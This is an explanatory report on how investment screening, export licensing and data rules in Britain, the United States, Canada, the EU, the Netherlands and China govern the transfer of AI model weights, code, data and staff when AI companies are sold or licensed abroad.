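# Government controls on transferring AI code, data and staff when AI companies are sold abroad

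## What leaves a country when an AI company is sold

An AI company's main product is software that learned its behaviour from data. When a foreign buyer takes over such a company or its main assets, the company's program code, trained models, data and skilled staff may also move abroad. Many governments examine these sales and can block them or attach binding conditions, such as a duty to keep the code in the country. In 2026 China went further and ordered the reversal of Meta's completed purchase of Manus, a start-up that had moved from China to Singapore.

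Sales of AI companies to foreign buyers are hard to police because little of what is sold is physical. A steelworks stays in the country after a foreign buyer takes it over, but the buyer of an AI company pays mostly for files, which anyone with access can copy, and for staff, who can resign.

Tarn Speech, an invented company, employs 40 people in one city. It has one model, which transcribes telephone calls and recognises who is speaking, and one dataset, 200,000 hours of recorded calls by people in its home country. A larger foreign company wants to buy it.

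### What an AI company consists of

Milbank's *AI* (2025), a law firm's guide to buying AI companies in the Asia-Pacific region, lists seven classes of asset in a typical deal, including computing capacity, certifications and the customer base. The assets that matter most to what leaves a country are source code, model weights, data, know-how and staff. Computing hardware also matters, but some developers rent it, and customs officers can stop chips at a border.

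Source code is the text that programmers write and computers execute. At Tarn it includes the scripts that clean the recordings, the training program and the application that customers use. Tarn can send the code as ordinary files and still keep an identical copy. Recovering it is difficult because a recipient can return one copy and keep another, and no inspection can prove that no copies remain. Departing founders may also recreate the code without taking any files, and Milbank advises buyers to include protections against this in the contract.

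Model weights are the numbers that a model learned in training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a model as layers of connected units. Each weight is the strength of one connection, and training adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. The trained weights are stored as a file. If Tarn's model has 10 billion weights and each takes two bytes, the file is 20 gigabytes, and a connection of one gigabit per second can send it abroad in under three minutes. Size gives little protection even to the largest models. *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has more than 2 trillion parameters (roughly, weights). A file that size still fits on a large hard drive.

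Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading AI system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes a model's weights as the end product of that whole investment, because a thief who obtains them can reproduce the model's abilities without doing the research.

Once a developer publishes weights for download, nobody can recall them. Hosting sites can remove their copies, which deters casual users, but anyone who saved the file can run, alter or share it out of the developer's sight, a point *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) also stresses. A private transfer to one buyer is easier to reverse because the seller's government knows who holds the copies, but the government still depends on that buyer to delete them all. Weights can leave a country lawfully through a sale or unlawfully through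 theft, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

An AI company's data is either training data, which the model learned from, or user data, which customers type, upload or say while using the product. Both move as files, often much bigger than the weights. Tarn's recordings, uncompressed and at telephone quality, fill about 12 terabytes, which would take roughly a day to transfer on the line that carried the weights in three minutes. Buyers value such collections. Milbank lists a set of images from 180 hospitals among the attractions of VinBrain, a Vietnamese medical AI company that the American chip maker Nvidia bought in December 2024.

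Once a foreign company has heard recordings of people's calls, deleting the recordings does not undo the disclosure or remove what a model has learned from them. In cases against Everalbum in 2021 and Rite Aid in 2023, the American regulator therefore ordered the deletion of both the unlawfully obtained data and the facial-recognition models trained on it.

Know-how is practical knowledge of how to build or run a system, much of it unwritten. Tarn's engineers know which training runs failed and why, and what they changed so the model could handle regional accents. They can pass this on, slowly and imperfectly, through a video call, a joint project or a week at the buyer's office. They still have the knowledge after sharing it, and no order can make the people they taught forget it. US export rules treat some teaching inside the United States as a "deemed export" when the person being taught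 is a foreign national.

Unlike code and data, staff cannot be copied, so if Tarn's chief scientist takes a job abroad, Tarn loses that person outright. The scientist may come back, but the new colleagues will keep what they learned. A group that leaves together also takes more with it than its members would if they left separately. In *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), the UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined how Microsoft recruited almost the entire team of Inflection, an American chatbot company. It concluded that Microsoft had gained a team that had established projects and shared ways of working and could start at once, and that Microsoft could not have got such a team by hiring people separately on the open market.

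Sources differ on how much each asset is worth without the others. *AI Security Priorities* treats weights alone as enough to erase years of technological advantage. The CMA placed more emphasis on staff, reasoning that AI technology ages so fast that intellectual property is unlikely to stay competitive unless an expert team keeps developing it. The two views fit different time horizons, since a buyer needs the weights to use Tarn's speech model next month but needs the engineers to sell a better model in two years.

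### Four forms of deal

A foreign buyer can get access to these assets through a share sale, an asset sale, a licence or a hiring deal, which differ as follows for Tarn.

| Form of deal | What the buyer obtains | What has to cross the border | What the seller's side keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share sale | Tarn itself, with everything it owns | Nothing at first | The former shareholders keep the money |
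| Asset sale | Chosen items, such as the weights and the dataset | Whatever the buyer wants to use abroad | The company and anything outside the contract |
| Licence | Permission to use the technology | A copy of the weights or code, unless the buyer uses them remotely | Ownership |
| Hiring deal | Key staff and a licence | The staff or their work, and usually a copy of the licensed technology | The company, its product and a smaller team |

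In a share sale, Tarn gets a new owner but remains the legal owner of its code, weights and data. No files move when the sale closes, and the engineers stay where they are. However, the new owner can appoint the directors, who can tell an engineer to copy the weights to a server abroad or open the code to the parent company's staff. That later step is the technology export, which means sending controlled technology across a border or granting a foreign party rights in it. It may happen months after the sale, without anyone signing a new agreement.

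The buyer's existing contracts can also give third parties access to the technology. In 2025 OpenAI reportedly agreed to pay $3 billion for Windsurf, a maker of AI coding tools. According to *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding*, the deal collapsed partly because Microsoft would have gained access to Windsurf's intellectual property through its relationship with OpenAI. A government that vets only the buyer could miss such a third party.

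An asset sale makes it clearer what is being transferred, because the contract has to list it. A licence grants permission to use the technology without transferring ownership. When the technology is a file, the practical difference from a sale can be small, because a licensee with its own copy of the weights can run them as well as an owner can, even if the contract forbids it. A licensee that only sends recordings to Tarn's servers receives transcripts and no weights, but it could still use those transcripts to train its own model, a technique called distillation.

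In a hiring deal, the buyer recruits a company's key staff and licenses its technology without buying the company, typically taking no shares or only a minority of them. *The Rise of the Pracquisition* (Hutchinson, 2026) distinguishes this from the older "acquihire", in which the buyer bought the whole company, mainly for its engineers.

In a March 2024 deal with Inflection, Microsoft offered jobs to the staff, took a non-exclusive licence to the company's intellectual property and paid for a waiver of legal claims over the hiring. Hutchinson gives the price as about $620 million for the licence and $30 million for the waiver. Microsoft argued to the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that individual employees had chosen to resign, that the licence only let them use their know-how without risk of being sued, and that Inflection still owned its products. The CMA looked at the substance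 of the deal and decided that Microsoft had acquired at least part of Inflection's business. Microsoft's agreement to lend some of the recruits back to Inflection for technical support during a transition period supports that view. Both companies were American, so the case concerned competition rather than a foreign sale, but a foreign buyer could use the same contracts.

A hiring deal can also include data. When Amazon hired the chief executive and key employees of the start-up Adept in 2024, it received a licence to Adept's AI systems and datasets, according to ABC News' *UK competition watchdog clears Microsoft's hiring of AI startup's core staff*.

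Windsurf was transferred in two of these forms. After OpenAI's purchase of the company fell through, Google paid $2.4 billion to hire its chief executive and senior researchers and to license some of its technology, without taking equity. Three days later another AI company, Cognition, bought what remained, which VentureBeat's *Remaining Windsurf team and tech acquired by Cognition* summarizes as the product and the users. An authority watching only for changes of ownership would have noticed Cognition's purchase but not Google's deal.

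### Who may own the company, and what may leave

A government can therefore regulate who owns Tarn separately from what leaves the country. Investment review covers ownership. Officials examine a foreign acquisition for risks to national security and can clear it, attach conditions or prohibit it. For what leaves the country, export rules cover technology, data rules cover personal and other sensitive records, and personnel rules cover people.

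A government that reviews only changes of ownership misses transfers that happen without one. Tarn, for example, could license its weights abroad and remain entirely locally owned. Relocation, which means moving a company's headquarters, staff and assets to another country, can also put a later sale beyond the reach of an ownership review. The Chinese law firm Dacheng pointed out in *China's Regulatory Toolkit for Meta's Acquisition of Manus* that a review limited to investments inside mainland China may not apply to the purchase of a company that has already restructured offshore. According to Dacheng, export control depends on whether controlled technology developed in China reached a foreign party "in any form" without permission.

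A government that restricts only transfers leaves the foreign owner in control of the company. Suppose it bans the export of Tarn's model weights but allows the sale. The owner can still decide what Tarn works on, whom it serves and whether it survives. It can fund the next model at its own laboratory and let Tarn's model become obsolete, without transferring any controlled files. The people who must obey the export ban also now work for an owner who would gain if they broke it.

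Timing is another reason to have both acquisition reviews and transfer rules. Officials can make a buyer return shares, but they cannot erase what it has been told about the technology. Some disclosure may precede the sale, because buyers inspect a company before buying it. Milbank recommends scanning the source code and carefully tracing the training data, with some of this work done before signing. Unless transfer rules already apply at that stage, parts of the technology may reach a foreign buyer or its advisers before there is any acquisition to review.

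### The aims of control

Which assets a government focuses on depends on its reason for the controls. When the reason is military or cyber security, the focus is on weights and code. Chan reports that China's commerce ministry cited national security when the country proposed new restrictions on AI exports in October 2026, and that the draft would prohibit the export of AI agents designed for national defence and critical information infrastructure. Tarn has no military customers, but a foreign intelligence service could use its model to pick one speaker out of thousands of intercepted calls.

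Governments may also want to keep an industrial lead, which a sale can threaten even if the buyer is harmless. China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) said in *商务部新闻发言人就调整《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》应询答记者问* (2025) that its list of controlled technologies serves national economic security and development interests, but it also spoke of promoting international technical cooperation. Analysts in the state-run newspaper Global Times, in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), described the industrial aim more bluntly as preventing the outflow of core technologies. If the CMA's reasoning about teams is right, an industrial lead depends at least as much on know-how and staff as on files.

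The aim of protecting citizens' data applies to Tarn's recordings, which may reveal callers' debts, illnesses and quarrels. Milbank finds that governments across the Asia-Pacific region increasingly require AI platforms to keep certain personal data within national borders. This aim applies just as much when a company's technology is ordinary.

Governments also want to limit the spread of dangerous capabilities to anyone, foreign or domestic. In its October 2026 statement, MOFCOM referred to preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control. In June the US Commerce Department had asked the AI company Anthropic, on national security grounds, to bar foreign nationals from two of its most powerful models. Chan says this restriction was later lifted. Weights matter most for limiting the spread, because anyone who holds them can remove a model's safeguards with a little further training. Controlling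 a sale achieves much less once the developer has published the weights. According to Global Times, the Chinese draft excludes technology already in the public domain. A company that has published its weights may still have secrets to sell, since most such developers withhold the training code and data.

Bargaining leverage is the hardest aim to document because governments seldom admit to it. The ministry told Global Times that its October draft targeted no particular country, but Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia whom Chan quotes, saw it as a response to Western sovereignty requirements on AI and other technologies. China has been more open about retaliation elsewhere. At a press conference in June 2026, MOFCOM (2026) said new export restrictions on ten American entities were partly a response to Washington's listing of Chinese firms as military companies. Those restrictions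 did not involve the sale of an AI company, but the power to approve such a sale gives a government similar leverage.

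## Investment review: how a government can stop a sale or attach terms

Investment review is the usual way for a government to control who owns an AI company. Countries differ in which deals the parties must file, how strong the evidence of risk has to be, and how long after a deal is completed officials can reopen it.

### A British review from start to finish

Suppose Tarn is British and an American company has agreed to buy all its shares. The National Security and Investment Act 2021, in force since 4 January 2022, governs the sale. It applies equally to British and foreign buyers, according to Ashurst's *UK national security and investment control regime*.

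A buyer must notify the government before acquiring more than 25 per cent of a company in certain sensitive sectors, including AI. Under the 2021 regulations, the AI category covers firms that develop AI to identify or track objects, people or events, for advanced robotics, or for cyber security, so it excludes many companies that merely use AI. Tarn's model recognises who is speaking, so its buyer would have to notify the government, and a purchase completed without approval would be legally void. The government has since proposed narrowing the compulsory category for AI and widening it for data centres, according to Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026).

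Officials first check that the filing is complete, which took 11 working days on average in the year to March 2026. They then have 30 working days to clear the deal or call it in for a full assessment. Ministers may call in a deal if they reasonably suspect that it has created, or could create, a risk to national security. They can do so for up to five years after the deal closes. Few deals are called in. Goodwin counts 1,324 filings in the year, while White & Case's *UK FDI* counts 60 call-ins, including four deals that nobody had notified.

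Ministers can also call in a purchase of assets alone. Lewis Silkin's *National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2023) lists trade secrets, source code, algorithms and software among the assets covered. A buyer who wanted only Tarn's weights would not have to file, but ministers could call in the purchase later.

During the assessment, ministers can make an interim order that binds the parties until the final decision. It can forbid them to close the deal, move assets or exchange confidential information. For an AI company, this order may matter more than the final decision because it can stop the buyer's engineers from reading the source code before the review ends.

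The assessment takes up to 30 working days, with a possible extension of 45 more, and longer if the buyer agrees. Without the buyer's agreement to extend further, the initial screening and assessment together take up to 105 working days, or about five months. Officials consider what the company does, who the buyer is and how much control the buyer would gain. In Tarn's case, they might ask whether a foreign intelligence service could use the speaker recognition, and whether the buyer has ties to one.

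A minister can intervene only after concluding that the deal more likely than not creates a national security risk, and must reasonably consider the remedy necessary and proportionate. The minister then makes a final order, which can set conditions, block the deal, or unwind it if it has already closed. Ministers made nine final orders in the year to March 2026, down from 17 the year before. Katten reports that eight of the nine allowed the deal to go ahead with conditions. Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* (2026) describes the fall as a possible sign that the government is becoming more selective. The number could also have fallen because the deals were less risky.

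### The American committee and its figures

If Tarn were American, the sale would be reviewed by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments chaired by the Treasury. Most filings are voluntary, according to CFIUS's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2025. Filing is compulsory for certain investments in companies with "critical technologies", which the rules define mainly using the American export control lists. It is also compulsory for some investments by buyers with substantial foreign-government ownership, including investments in companies that hold sensitive personal data. The buyer of an American AI company may therefore have to check the export rules to learn whether it must file.

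Buyers have good reason to file with CFIUS even when they don't have to. Once CFIUS clears a deal, neither it nor the President will normally reopen it unless the parties misstated something important or seriously breached their conditions. HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) stresses that CFIUS's power to call in an uncleared deal never expires.

The parties can submit a short declaration, which CFIUS must answer within 30 days, or a full notice. A notice starts a 45-day review. CFIUS can add a 45-day investigation and, in extraordinary circumstances, another 15 days, after which the President has 15 days to decide. That makes 120 calendar days at most, but parties often restart the process by withdrawing a notice and filing a new one. They withdrew 61 of the 207 notices filed in 2025 and refiled 51 of those 61. In most cases CFIUS had told them that the deal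 posed a security risk, and they wanted more time to consider CFIUS's conditions.

CFIUS can clear a deal or set conditions, usually through a mitigation agreement, which is a contract between the parties and the government. Only the President can prohibit a deal or order a buyer to sell a company it has already bought. To do so, the President must find credible evidence that the foreign buyer "might" act in a way that threatens to impair national security, and must find that other laws don't give adequate protection. The "might" standard is easier to meet than the British balance of probabilities. American courts cannot review the President's findings.

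In 2025 CFIUS handled 140 declarations and 207 notices. It cleared 15 of the notices, about 7 per cent, with mitigation agreements. That percentage slightly understates how often deals end in conditions, because one deal can produce several notices. Excluding the 37 notices that parties withdrew and refiled within the year leaves 170 deals, and almost 9 per cent of those ended in mitigation agreements. In seven more cases the parties abandoned the deal because CFIUS could find no adequate conditions or because they rejected the ones it offered. Including abandoned deals, interim measures and two presidential prohibitions brings the total to 25 notices, or about 12 per cent of the 207.

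Pillsbury's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* notes that, by several measures, CFIUS used mitigation less in 2025. It attributes this partly to lapses in government funding, which suspended CFIUS's deadlines, and says the drop in mitigation agreements is consistent with the administration's policy of speeding up investment. CFIUS classifies companies by standard industry codes, which have no category for AI, so its public figures don't show how AI companies fared.

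In 2025, CFIUS set conditions that included limits on transferring intellectual property and technical information, rules on who may use certain systems, and requirements to keep some facilities and operations in the United States. In some cases the company must notify the government before it changes where it stores data, and the government can object. Several of these conditions would suit Tarn because they restrict both who owns the company and what leaves it after the sale.

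CFIUS also looks for deals that nobody filed. Its staff identified thousands of possible cases in 2025, examined 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and requested filings for nine. A small AI company's sale could easily go unnoticed among so many candidates, though CFIUS might still find it later and use its permanent call-in power.

### Canadian undertakings and the new European minimum

A 2024 amendment to the Investment Canada Act gave Canada's ministers more flexible powers. The industry minister can now impose interim conditions during a national security review, after consulting the public safety minister. The minister can also accept binding written promises from the buyer, called undertakings, if they address the risk. Previously, only the cabinet could set conditions on security grounds, and only at the end of the review.

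Canada also uses undertakings for economic aims. In a separate review of large takeovers, the buyer must show that the deal is likely to be of "net benefit" to the country, and buyers commonly promise to keep a head office, jobs or research there. British ministers cannot demand such promises under the 2021 Act for purely economic reasons. A company of Tarn's size would rarely reach the financial threshold for Canada's net benefit review, so its buyer would normally face only the security review.

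Each EU member state runs its own review and makes its own decisions, but a revised EU regulation now sets a common minimum. The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The New Foreign Investment Screening Regulation*. Member states must update their laws by 17 January 2028, according to Paul, Weiss' *The New EU FDI Screening Regulation*. From then on, foreign buyers will need approval before they invest in companies in certain listed sectors, including AI, according to Jones Day's *Foreign Investment Screening in the EU* (2026). All 27 countries already have some form of screening, so the larger change is the common list of sectors.

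The list may cover only part of the AI industry. Mondaq's *Update to the EU FDI Screening Regulation*, an analysis based on press releases that preceded the final text, says the list focuses on general-purpose AI (models that can perform many different tasks) relevant to space or defence. If so, Tarn's transcription model would probably fall outside the European minimum, although a member state could still cover it under stricter national rules.

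The regulation also addresses two ways of avoiding a review. It covers foreign investors who buy through a subsidiary inside the EU, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council approves new framework on screening foreign direct investments* (2026). Member states must also be able to call in deals for review that nobody notified. This power lasts at least 15 months after closing, and up to five years in some countries, according to Arthur Cox's *FDI Screening in Ireland*.

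### Oxford Ionics, Solvinity and Nexperia

Most reviews stay secret. CFIUS must keep filings confidential, the British government has to publish a notice only when it makes a final order, and the Dutch screening office comments publicly only on complete prohibitions under its telecommunications rules. As a result, the cases outsiders can study are mostly those where a government intervened.

Oxford Ionics builds quantum computers, Solvinity hosts government computer systems and Nexperia makes chips. None is an AI company, but they are useful analogies because the governments wanted to protect things that an AI company also has, such as specialist staff, sensitive data and technical knowledge.

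In September 2025 the UK government allowed IonQ, an American quantum computing company, to buy all the shares of Oxford Ionics on two conditions, published in its *Acquisition of Oxford Ionics Limited by IonQ Inc* (2025). The companies must host current and future generations of Oxford Ionics' hardware in the UK, where it will be available for independent assessment as part of government programmes. They must also keep Oxford Ionics' science, engineering and infrastructure functions in the UK, including suitably qualified staff, "tangible and intangible assets" and the capacity to manufacture the hardware.

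Both conditions require something to stay in the country, but neither, as published, forbids IonQ to copy designs to the United States or to have the Oxford engineers teach American colleagues. These conditions still protect a good deal when the product is a quantum computer, which is hard to reproduce even with the designs. In Tarn's case they would protect much less, since the buyer could keep the weights in Britain, as ordered, and run an identical copy abroad. Other British orders have gone further, and Katten mentions restrictions on transferring intellectual property or data among the conditions ministers have used.

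The Dutch government banned the takeover of Solvinity outright. Solvinity runs the platform for DigiD, the login that Dutch citizens use for government services. Kyndryl, an American IT company, had agreed to buy Solvinity in a deal worth €100 million, according to Darroch (2026) in *Solvinity calls for Dutch government to review takeover ban*. The competition authority cleared the deal in February 2026, but it had assessed only competition, and the screening office was still reviewing security.

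On 25 May 2026 Willemijn Aerdts, the state secretary responsible, prohibited the purchase under telecommunications law. The review had been running since Kyndryl's filing on 21 November 2025. In a letter to parliament, the Dutch government's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2026), Aerdts attributed the timing to serious signs that the parties were about to complete the deal.

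Loyens & Loeff's *Dutch court rejects request to suspend prohibition* explains that the screening office feared American authorities could use American law to obtain sensitive information from Solvinity through its new owner. This risk came from ownership alone, so it would have existed even if every server had stayed in the Netherlands. Tarn's call recordings could raise the same problem. Nieuws.nl's *Solvinity-verkoop* (2026) also reports a fear that the American government could have DigiD shut down, and that Kyndryl could promise parliament only to do its best to keep the data safe.

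In its *Media statement* (2026), Kyndryl complained that "politicization" had overshadowed the benefits of the deal. Aerdts said the review was neutral between countries and based on risk. In July a Rotterdam court refused to suspend the ban, mainly because it saw no urgency. The judge found that Aerdts could reasonably regard the purchase as a threat, but said the government still had to consider whether a measure short of a ban would be enough. The court also criticised Aerdts for trying to withhold too much information.

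Aerdts reached the same conclusion in October after further research, according to the Dutch government's *Afronding bezwaarprocedure voorgenomen overname van Solvinity* (2026). The company behind Solvinity had appealed to the courts by 3 December, so a judge may still decide whether conditions could have replaced the ban.

When the Dutch economics minister invoked the Goods Availability Act over Nexperia on 30 September 2025, there was no sale to review. The Dutch chip maker already belonged to Wingtech, a Chinese company. This was the first use of the law since 1952, according to Evertiq's *Netherlands lifts control of Nexperia after talks with China* (2025). Nexperia's chief executive had allegedly tried to transfer product assets, technology and knowledge to a foreign entity.

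The order barred Nexperia and about 30 subsidiaries from changing their assets, intellectual property, personnel or operations for a year, Jiemian reports. According to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025), the minister could block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia's future as a Dutch and European business, but ordinary production could continue. In separate proceedings started by other directors, an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive and placed the company's shares under management.

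According to Taylor Wessing (2025), China responded in October with an export ban on Nexperia's Chinese factory, and carmakers that relied on its chips feared major disruption. The minister suspended the order on 19 November. Loyens & Loeff notes that Nexperia still has one duty, to tell the minister about any transfer of production resources and knowledge between its sites.

The dispute continued after the suspension. Nexperia lost control of five Chinese subsidiaries in the last quarter of 2025 and recorded one-off losses of $1.18 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* reports that Wingtech was still contesting control of the company in September 2026. The minister's order and the court's measures took effect within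 days of each other, so it is hard to say how much of the damage each caused. But the minister's power to freeze decisions in the Netherlands could not make factories in China keep supplying chips.

### Deals that escape review

A company can relocate before a sale, as Manus did, and the move may involve no new owner for officials to review. Some governments can still review part of such a business. Lewis Silkin notes that British ministers can review foreign assets used in connection with UK activities or to supply UK customers. If Tarn moved abroad but kept its British customers, ministers might retain some power over the sale. However, they would struggle to enforce an order against a company with no staff or property in the UK.

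Investment review covers licences in some countries but not in others. CFIUS reviews acquisitions of American businesses and certain investments in them, so a foreign company that only licenses Tarn's weights would usually fall outside its powers. When Congress widened those powers in 2018, it considered extending them to some transfers of intellectual property through joint ventures and similar arrangements, but left those transfers to export controls. British ministers have wider powers, because gaining the right to use an asset can count as acquiring control of it. In July 2022 they blocked a licence that would have let a Chinese company use vision-sensing technology from the University of Manchester.

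Hiring deals are even harder to review. The British inquiry into Microsoft's deal with Inflection was a competition case. A national security review requires someone to be acquiring a company or an asset, so it does not cover an engineer's resignation. If a foreign buyer hired Tarn's team and licensed its model, British ministers could call in the licence and prohibit it, but the engineers could still take the jobs and build a similar model for their new employer.

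## China's export licensing of AI technology

Export licensing can cover technology licences and relocations that investment review may miss. China has used it to regulate civilian technology for more than two decades. In October 2026 it proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of controlled technologies, and since the proposal companies have had to register before exporting any of them. The sale of a whole company can count as an export.

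### The export catalogue

China's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export divides technology into three classes. Companies may not export prohibited technology, and they need a licence to export restricted technology, according to China Daily's *New catalogue of technologies prohibited and restricted from export published* (2025). They can export unlisted technology without a licence. They only have to register the contract with the commerce authorities, and the contract is valid even before registration. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that has translated the catalogue, notes that the restricted list is much longer than the prohibited one.

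China's regulations on technology imports and exports, in force since 2002, define a technology export as moving technology out of China through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation. This includes assigning or licensing patents, passing on trade secrets and providing technical services. If Tarn were Chinese, a contract for its engineers to teach at a foreign laboratory could count as an export of what they taught.

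The commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and the science ministry have revised the catalogue several times since 2001, sometimes shortening it. In August 2020 they restricted exports of some AI technologies, including personalised content recommendation. This came three weeks after President Trump ordered a ban on transactions with TikTok's owner, ByteDance, according to Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China*. In December 2023 the ministries cut the catalogue from 164 entries to 134, according to Covington's *China Revises Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2023). The Chinese law firm Han Kun, in *因时而变* (2024), considered the cuts good news for internet and AI companies expanding abroad.

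In July 2025 the ministries added several battery-making technologies to the catalogue. CSET interprets this as a sign that China is confident it leads the world in them. If so, China tends to add a technology once it has a lead to protect.

China controls dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, under a separate system based on the Export Control Law of 2020. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued detailed rules for this system in 2024, and CSET's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2026) translates them. The catalogue applies when technology crosses the border, while the Export Control Law also applies when a Chinese person or organisation provides a controlled item to a foreign one inside China, much like the American rule on deemed exports. An AI company with military customers may have to check both systems before a sale.

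### Applying for a licence

The 2002 regulations and the two ministries' 2009 measures, not the catalogue, explain how officials decide on licences for restricted technology. Suppose Tarn is Chinese, its speaker recognition is on the restricted list, and a foreign company wants to buy the model.

Tarn applies to its provincial commerce department before it has a contract. Officials have 30 working days to decide. On the commercial side, they consider whether the export fits China's trade and industrial policies and its international commitments. On the technical side, they consider whether it would endanger national security and whether it fits science and technology policy. These tests are much broader than Britain's national security test, so Chinese officials could refuse Tarn a licence to keep a promising industry at home.

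If officials approve the application, Tarn receives a letter of intent. It may not hold substantive negotiations with the buyer or sign a contract until it has this letter. Tarn then submits the signed contract and a list of the technical documents it will export, and officials have another 15 working days to check both. The contract takes effect on the day they issue the licence. Tarn also needs the licence to deal with customs, the tax office and its bank.

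The two official stages take up to 45 working days, plus the time spent negotiating. For the sale of a company, the order of the steps matters more than how long they take. British and American officials usually examine a deal after the parties have negotiated it, when the buyer may already have inspected the source code. A Chinese seller of restricted technology needs permission before substantive negotiations begin. In principle, this protects the know-how that a buyer would pick up while inspecting the company, although the parties and officials could disagree about when talks became substantive.

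### The October 2026 draft

Chinese officials spent months discussing AI controls with companies before publishing a proposal. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks, beginning in June 2026, between the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer Zhipu. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. By late July the consultation also covered training data and chip designs, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026). Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies* reported that the controls might apply to both closed models and models with downloadable weights, including some unreleased ones.

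On 16 October the two ministries published their draft, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), known in English as Announcement No. 48. It would add 40 technologies to the catalogue, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. Fourteen would be prohibited and 26 restricted. The AI entries cover large models, agents (systems that use other software to carry out tasks in many steps), computing clusters and information processing.

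The table lists the main AI entries. Most come from Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which translates parts of the draft's first annex. The entry on agents for sensitive uses comes from Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026).

| Technology | Proposed class | Threshold or description |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Restricted | At least 10²⁶ training operations, or at least 2 trillion parameters, or a global top-ten rank on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export |
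| Large models trained on "core data" | Prohibited | Models trained on China's core data and then offered as a service |
| Advanced agents | Restricted | Measures include dividing a task into at least 20 steps, running at least 60 agents at once and using at least 200 tools |
| Agents for sensitive uses | Prohibited | High-performance agents built specially or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work |
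| Computing clusters | Restricted | Technology for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips |
| AI chips | Restricted | Design at 14 nanometres or below, and advanced packaging |

"Core data" is the most sensitive category in China's data law. It covers data related to national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests.

The draft would also prohibit exporting technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, but would only restrict exports of technology that uses AI to search for software flaws. Defenders need to find flaws before attackers do, which is a plausible reason to license these exports instead of banning them.

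A large model is restricted if it meets any one of the three tests, which can give different results. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of weights used per token (word fragment) times the number of tokens in the training data. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. Suppose a model has 2 trillion weights, uses 50 billion at a time and is trained on 30 trillion tokens. Its training takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of the compute threshold, but the model is still restricted because of its total number of weights.

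Several Chinese models are already near or above the size threshold. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 has 2.4 trillion, according to East Money's *模型参数越来越大 国产算力如何适配？* (2026). DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, according to Huxiu's *中国AI大迁徙* (2026). It could still qualify through its training compute or its ranking. The ministry has not said which companies' models it expects the draft to cover.

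The ranking test is the least predictable because it depends on what competitors release. A model in the top ten at its launch may drop out a few months later, so a company could avoid this test by waiting to export. Rankings also differ between evaluations, and a company might need to know which ones officials consider "mainstream". The size and compute tests are easier to apply, but they will cover a growing number of ordinary models as the industry grows unless the ministries raise the thresholds.

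Small companies may need licences too. Global Times reports that the draft would restrict voiceprint recognition, which identifies people by their voices. Tarn's model has 10 billion weights, far below the threshold for large models, but it can recognise speakers, so the voiceprint entry could cover it.

### Registration before export

The new prohibitions and licence requirements will apply only once the ministries adopt the revised catalogue. From 16 October until the revised catalogue takes effect, anyone who wants to export a technology in the draft must first register on MOFCOM's online system.

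Announcement No. 48 names three events that require registration:

- transferring ownership of the technology abroad, for example by assigning intellectual property
- licensing technology from China for use abroad
- a change in the owner or actual controller of technology in China to a party outside the country

MOFCOM can also require registration in other situations by issuing a notice.

The change-of-control rule matters most for company sales because it makes a share sale subject to registration even if no files are transferred when the deal closes. Chinese company law defines an actual controller as someone who can direct a company through investment, agreements or other arrangements, so a buyer might count as one without owning most of the shares.

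A relocation could also require registration. If Tarn's founders set up a company in Singapore and transferred the technology to it, its owner would be foreign even though the same people were in charge. That was less clear when Manus moved.

A foreign investor who buys a small stake and gains no control would not trigger any of the three named events. The rules would cover only part of a hiring deal. The buyer's licence to use Tarn's technology abroad would require registration, but an engineer's resignation would not, unless MOFCOM used its power to add situations.

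The registration duty also covers exports that had begun but were unfinished on 16 October, so companies cannot avoid it by pointing to an earlier contract. For example, a sale signed in September and due to close in December would need registration before it closed if the company owned a technology in the draft.

Exporters state on the form who is sending and receiving the technology, the destination country, the intended use and the export's value. According to MOFCOM, they must judge for themselves whether the draft covers their technology. A company that is unsure has good reason to register anyway, since filling in a form is less trouble than a dispute with the ministry during a sale.

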